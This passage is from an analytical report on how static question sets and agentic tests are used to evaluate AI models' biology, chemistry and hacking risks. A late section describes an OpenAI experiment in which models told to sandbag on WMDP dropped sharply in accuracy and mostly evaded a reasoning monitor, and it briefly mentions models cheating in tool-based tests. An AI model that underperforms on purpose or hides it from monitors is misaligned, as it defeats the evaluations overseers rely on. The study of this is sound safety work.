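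Trials also take so long that developers have already replaced the tested models by the time the results come out, as happened with Active Site's trial. Agentic tests have a milder version of the same problem. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and its page listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models without a time horizon.

### Which faults come from asking questions

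Two faults belong mainly to the question format. A model can guess an answer from the wording of the options, and a single reply can't show whether the model would notice and correct a mistake. Agentic tasks largely remove both faults, although a carelessly chosen variable name can still allow some guessing.

Saturation, leaks and faulty scoring affect any fixed test, because models improve, the items spread, and errors remain until someone checks. Tests differ in how easily evaluators can replace their items. Researchers disclose new software flaws all the time, so OpenAI could rebuild ExploitBench from recent ones. Biology items are harder to replace, because someone has to run new experiments or write new protocols.

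Evaluators of hacking can also give a model real software to attack, which removes the limit set by a test's author. OpenAI had Astra attack a widely used browser, and it succeeded after 29 hours. Experts discovered that the copy it attacked lacked some of the real product's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. The first result was misleading, much like one scored with a faulty answer key, but the experts caught the problem because they examined the attack instead of only recording a pass.

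Models can still refuse tasks in tests that aren't fixed, because refusals come from safety training. These tests also can't measure real harm directly. Evaluators can't ethically let anyone complete a real attack, so even the best trial uses a harmless substitute.

The kind of cheating METR found comes from giving a model tools. Question sets avoid this cheating, because a model that answers in one turn without tools has no test environment to exploit.

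## What are static tests still used for?

Developers have retired several question sets since 2024, but OpenAI still runs four such sets on its strongest model, and some smaller developers depend on them more heavily. A score seldom settles whether a model is dangerous. Evaluators mostly use scores to decide what to do next, such as studying the model more closely or adding safeguards.

### Screening models before costlier tests

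An evaluator with many models and a limited budget can use question sets to decide which models to test further. Only models that score above a threshold go on to agentic tasks, expert red-teaming and perhaps a trial with people. Screening this way makes sense because a model that lacks the necessary knowledge can't give much help.

Suppose an evaluator has 20 models to check. Per model, the question sets cost $1,000 to run and the full suite of other tests costs $200,000. Putting every model through the full suite would cost $4 million. If 15 models fall below the threshold on the question sets, the evaluator runs the full suite on only the other five and spends $1.02 million in total. If all 20 exceed it, the evaluator spends $4.02 million, slightly more than if it had skipped the questions.

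At these prices, screening pays for itself if it clears even one model in 200, so its cost is rarely a reason to stop. The bigger worry is that it clears a dangerous model. Suppose three of the 20 are dangerous and each has a 95% chance of exceeding the threshold. The chance that all three go on to the full suite is only 86%. Lowering the threshold to catch each of them 99% of the time raises that to 97%. If the lower threshold also sends eight models on instead of five, the three extra runs of the full suite cost $600,000.

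A threshold for screening should be lower than a threshold for judging a model dangerous, because the next stage of testing will correct a false alarm but nobody will look again at a model that the evaluator has cleared.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used biology and chemistry benchmarks to screen 18 models from seven developers. The lab wrote that human uplift studies would measure the risk most directly, but it chose automated benchmarks as proxies that give a preliminary risk level and show when fuller testing is warranted. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, and yellow calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release. The lab could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry, and said that any stronger claim would need deeper assessment.

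The laboratory's hacking results offer a rough check on whether screening works, because they include scores on both questions and hands-on tasks. The laboratory tested the 18 models in 21 configurations, running some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each configuration answered several sets of security questions and attempted PACEBench, which requires an agent to exploit known flaws in real software.

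Nine configurations scored below 70% on SecEval, one of the question sets. On PACEBench, the harder test, eight of these scored zero and the other, Mistral Small 3.1, scored 6.7%. Of the 12 configurations at or above 70% on SecEval, nine scored above zero on PACEBench, and the best reached 41.7%. An evaluator who had used 70% on SecEval as the cutoff would have skipped nine PACEBench runs and missed only one score above zero.

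That cutoff looks good partly because it was picked after the results were known. A cutoff of 71% would also have cleared GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 16.7% and 26.7% on PACEBench. High scores were much less informative than low ones. On another set, CyberMetric, Gemini 2.5 Flash tied at 88.8% with three other configurations that solved nothing on PACEBench.

### When every leading model passes

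Static tests are useful as a filter only if some models fail them, and in biology nearly every model now passes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares Reflection's model Beam with 12 other open-weight models. The 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61% on SecureBio's human pathogen questions, where the reference score for experts is 31%, and between 43.2% and 59.3% on the molecular biology questions, where it is 33%. A filter set at expert level therefore passes not only the strongest closed models but also these 13, which anyone can download.

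Static tests still work for screening out models that lack dangerous knowledge because they are small or because their developers kept it from them. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models the Shanghai laboratory tested, had the lowest SecEval score, 40.5%. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data would also fall below an expert threshold. Developers can also run static tests on early versions of a large model to find out when in training the costly tests become necessary. These are seldom the models people worry about most, but there are too many of them to study each one closely.

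Evaluators could also compare a model with other models instead of with experts. A model that scores below one that has already been through the full suite probably needs less testing, even if both beat the experts. This works only if question scores put models in roughly the right order, and Beam's results cast doubt on that. Among the 13 models, Beam came first on the human pathogen questions and eighth on molecular biology. It came eleventh on two agentic tasks in ABC-Bench that test DNA handling.

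Screening Beam on the pathogen questions would have made it look riskier than it was on those tasks, which is the safer mistake. Such screening could also make a model look less risky than it is. Kimi K3 scored slightly below Beam on virology questions but led all 13 models at avoiding DNA suppliers' checks, with 46.2% against Beam's 27.9%.

So the objection holds for expert-level thresholds applied to recent large models. For those models, OpenAI has in effect moved the filter up to the laboratory-prediction tests it uses for the Critical threshold. Astra still fails those tests.

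### A reason for precaution

OpenAI treats Astra as High capability in biology partly because the model exceeds the indicative thresholds on three of four question sets. OpenAI also bases the model's chemistry rating on these tests. It considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones, so it concentrates on biology and uses those results as indicators for both.

If OpenAI retires the two question sets that it thinks may be saturated, Astra will be left with one pass (VCT) and one fail (short-answer ProtocolQA). That split would be a poor reason to remove Astra's safeguards, since retiring a test doesn't change what the model can do. But unless OpenAI adds new sets, it would have a less clear trigger for safeguards on its next model.

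Elon Musk's company xAI also responded to question scores with safeguards. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company reported these results, which it measured with safeguards removed:

| Test | Grok 4 (developer version) | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| VCT, text questions only | 60% | 22.1% |
| BioLP-bench | 47% | 38.4% |
| WMDP, biology | 87% | none given |
| WMDP, chemistry | 83% | none given |
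| WMDP, cybersecurity | 79% | none given |

Because of Grok 4's biology and chemistry scores, xAI put filters on all its products to block detailed help with the critical steps towards biological and chemical weapons. It did not add a similar filter for hacking, although Grok 4 scored 79% on the cybersecurity questions. For hacking, xAI also had results from hands-on tests. Grok 4 solved 43% of a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, and outside testers found that it remained below a human professional at complete attacks. xAI reported no hands-on test in biology or chemistry that could outweigh the question scores, so it relied on those scores.

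xAI judged that Grok 4 posed a low overall risk of malicious use despite its scores, because of the model's safeguards. It noted that a high score shows more ability to enable weapons development, "not necessarily increased risk". The judgement therefore depends on how well the filters and refusals work, which the question sets can't measure. With its safeguards on, Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests xAI tried, even with jailbreaks added, but it complied with 14% of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, where the model acts with tools.

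### Comparing models across companies and over time

Evaluators also still use question sets to compare many models. Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which compares models regularly. According to the LessWrong post *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the platform follows models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, and its first report was for the third quarter of 2025.

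Concordia AI built its monitoring platform because developers' reports on their own models lack common standards and independent checks, and occasional outside tests don't show changes over time. Monitoring many models every few months is practical only with tests that are cheap to repeat.

A series of comparisons is useful only if it continues. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the Shanghai laboratory's February 2026 update to its risk report, covers five areas of risk but not biology or chemistry. It therefore can't show whether the models that the laboratory suspected of being in the yellow zone have since moved to another zone.

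The UK AI Security Institute uses its own tests to track progress. It reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions, writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. The report charts the best score so far in each field, which shows how far the frontier has moved but would not show when a newer model scores lower than an older one.

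SecureBio's question sets currently provide the most detailed comparison between open and closed models. Reflection ran four of them on the 13 open-weight models, three times each, and SecureBio ran at least three on Astra. The hardest set, World-Class Bio, has 96 questions that describe research scenarios and require written answers. Answering may involve interpreting an experimental finding or combining ideas from different branches of biology.

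| Question set | Reference score for experts | Beam | Best of the 13 open-weight models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (200 questions) | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | not reported |
| VCT-v2 (107 text questions for open models) | 21.1% | 52.0% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 57.7% |
| Human pathogens (100 questions) | 31% | 61.0% | 61.0% (Beam) | 65.9% |
| World-Class Bio (96 questions) | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 61.6% |

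Astra leads the best open-weight model by one to five points on virology and human pathogens, but by almost 14 on World-Class Bio. If the gap is real, anyone can now download a model that knows roughly as much about laboratory troubleshooting as the best closed models, which still have an advantage in rare specialist knowledge. This suggests that harder sets are worth writing, even though Astra did not rank above its predecessor on World-Class Bio.

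The comparison is rough, however. SecureBio's figures for Astra leave out refused questions, while Reflection's count refusals as wrong. Reflection also used a jury of three open-weight models to grade the written answers. The main uncertainty comes from the size of the set. With 96 independent questions, a score near 40% has a margin of about ten points either way. But Reflection notes that the questions belong to 46 scenarios, some with as many as six questions, and a model that misunderstands a scenario may get every question about it wrong. If each scenario counted as one question, the margin would be about 14 points, as large as Astra's lead.

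Scores on VCT also can't be compared reliably unless readers know which edition each developer used and whether it included the questions with images. xAI reported 60% for Grok 4 in August 2025, and SecureBio measured 57.8% for Astra a year later, but xAI left out the questions with images and SecureBio didn't. xAI also reported 71% for the version of Grok 4 in its consumer apps. Reflection used only the text questions from a revised edition, VCT-v2, in which 172 of the 279 questions need images.

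### Showing that a release adds little risk

Reflection used these comparisons to argue that releasing Beam was acceptable. Under its safety framework, a model is rated "Limited" if it is not materially more dangerous than comparable open-weight models. The reasoning is that anyone who wants to misuse an open model can already download the others, so only the additional risk counts.

For chemical weapons, Reflection reported only one capability test in detail, WMDP-Chem, which consists of the 408 chemistry questions in WMDP. The 13 models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, and Beam scored 62.4%. Corrected for guessing among four options, Beam's score is about 50% and that of the best model, GLM-5.3, is about 71%. With 408 questions, the margin of error on Beam's uncorrected score is nearly five points either way, so Beam is clearly behind GLM-5.3 but not clearly ahead of the weakest model.

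Reflection acknowledged, as Li and colleagues had, that a model may know the facts but fail to combine them to complete a task with many steps. It added that the score doesn't show whether a model would give dangerous help in a conversation. Reflection also scored the models by their answer probabilities, which may underestimate those that need to reason before answering. But it scored all 13 models the same way, so this matters more for the individual scores than for the comparison between models.

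The score supports the claim that Beam adds little to the chemical knowledge in other open models. It doesn't support another of Reflection's conclusions, that Beam's chemical knowledge "remains at the level of general, publicly available science". WMDP leaves out information that its developers thought too sensitive to publish, so it can't show whether a model's knowledge goes beyond public science.

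Reflection had more evidence in biology. Besides the question sets and the agentic tasks, it measured how often Beam refused the high-risk prompts in BioTIER. Beam refused 64.6% of them, ranking second of the 13 models. Reflection also asked 20 people without a science education to spend five hours planning how to reconstruct a known pandemic virus, half of them using Beam and half using Kimi K3. Experts wrote the rubric for scoring the plans.

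Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one person produced about 85% of Kimi K3's total. Reflection acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant, yet concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion because every participant had a model and there was no internet-only group. It is slightly better evidence for the narrower claim that Beam helps no more than Kimi K3, but with ten people in each group, it could easily miss a large difference in either direction.

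A more general problem with judging each release against the models already available is that small gains can add up unnoticed. Suppose developers treat a one-point gain on a question set as immaterial. After ten releases, each a point above the last, the best open model would be ten points higher, although no single release had counted as adding risk. Beam's score on the human pathogen questions was the highest of the 13, 0.3 points above GLM-5.2. That difference is noise, but others will now judge the next model against a field that includes Beam. Comparing new models with a fixed reference model, as well as with the latest ones, would make this drift visible.

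### What the European rules accept

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, also allows static tests. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models.

The chapter requires evaluations that are at least state of the art, and its examples of suitable methods are question-and-answer sets, benchmarks, task-based tests, red-teaming, human uplift studies and simulations. Developers can't rely on question sets alone, because they must also do open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. They must also try to draw out a model's full abilities, as a realistic attacker would, so a low score from a model that kept refusing would be weak evidence.

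Question sets have two further roles in the Code. Developers have to keep checking a model between full assessments, and can use lighter tests for this, including automated ones. They can also argue that a new model is as safe as an earlier one that meets the Code's conditions for a safe reference. One requirement is that the new model score no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.

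Reflection made a similar argument for Beam, but the Code is stricter because it also requires that no other known difference between the models would increase the risk. That requirement matters because two models that both score near the maximum on a benchmark would look equal even if they weren't. The Code doesn't list approved benchmarks, so a developer who relied on WMDP would have to argue that it still counts as state of the art, which would be difficult for a frontier model.

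### Measuring what a model doesn't know

WMDP has held up better as a test of whether hazardous knowledge has been removed from a model, one of the uses Li and colleagues designed it for. Saturation is not a problem for this use, because a model that normally scores 85% on the four-option questions can fall as far as 25%, the score expected from random guessing.

Removing dangerous knowledge matters most for open-weight models. People who download a model can retrain it to stop refusing, but they can't easily make it use knowledge it never had. SecureBio reports in its review of 2025 that it gave frontier developers lists of dangerous biological topics for filtering training data. Developers who use such lists need a way to check whether the filtering worked. Reflection plans to add filters for particular harms to its future training data. Comparing a later model's WMDP-Chem score with Beam's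 62.4% would be a simple first measure of their effect.

The tester has to make sure that the low score comes from missing knowledge. Questions that a model can answer by picking the longest option are useless for this, so the 868 questions that O'Brien and colleagues kept are a better test than the whole biology set. A model could also know the answers and give wrong ones on purpose, which is called sandbagging.

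OpenAI also used WMDP to study sandbagging. Question sets suit this work because every question has a fixed answer, so a tester can ask each one with and without an instruction to underperform and see which answers change. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on 400 WMDP questions, the accuracy of both fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. That drop would take a model from above an 80% threshold to well below it.

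OpenAI then checked whether a monitor that reads a model's reasoning could spot the questions the model had failed on purpose. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all of Sol's cases but under 11% of Astra's. Part of the monitoring system that OpenAI uses in its products caught almost none of either model's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag in secret.

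OpenAI had to instruct the models to underperform, so the experiment doesn't show that Astra would do it unprompted. But screening and knowledge removal both depend on trusting low scores, and the experiment gives evaluators a reason to trust them less as models get better at controlling what their reasoning reveals. For now the problem is mostly hypothetical in biology, because frontier models score high. It would become practical if a new model scored lower than its predecessors and its developer wanted to relax safeguards because of that score.

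### What developers and institutes report

The table shows what the main developers and two government institutes have reported about biology and chemistry. The documents differ in age, and the rows for Google DeepMind and Meta are current only to June 2025, when Ho and Berg reviewed their model cards.

| Organisation | Document | Tests reported | Conclusion or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra card, September 2026 | Four question sets for the High level; four laboratory-prediction tests for Critical; outside testing by SecureBio | High as a precaution, not Critical |
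| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 card, 2025, and later cards | Ten biological tests for Opus 4, four of them question sets; protocol-writing trials with experts, continued up to Opus 4.6 | ASL-3 protections from Opus 4 onward, because it couldn't rule out the risk |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro card, 2025 | Five biological tests, four of them question sets | No clear thresholds for individual tests |
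| xAI | Grok 4 card, August 2025 | WMDP, the text questions in VCT, BioLP-bench | Low risk, with filters for biology and chemistry |
| Meta | Model card reviewed in June 2025 | Some testing, including red-teaming, without details | No clear thresholds for individual tests |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Evaluation of GPT-5.5, 2026 | Comparison with a version of GPT-5 without refusal training | No broad increase in biological capabilities relevant to national security |
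| AISI (UK) | *Frontier AI Trends Report* | Open-ended questions, protocol writing and troubleshooting, compared with PhD-level experts | Models outperform the experts |

The two institutes asked different questions from the developers and from each other. AISI compared models with human experts, while the US center compared one model with an earlier one. A model can therefore score far above the experts in AISI's tests and still show no meaningful advance over the earlier model in the US center's.
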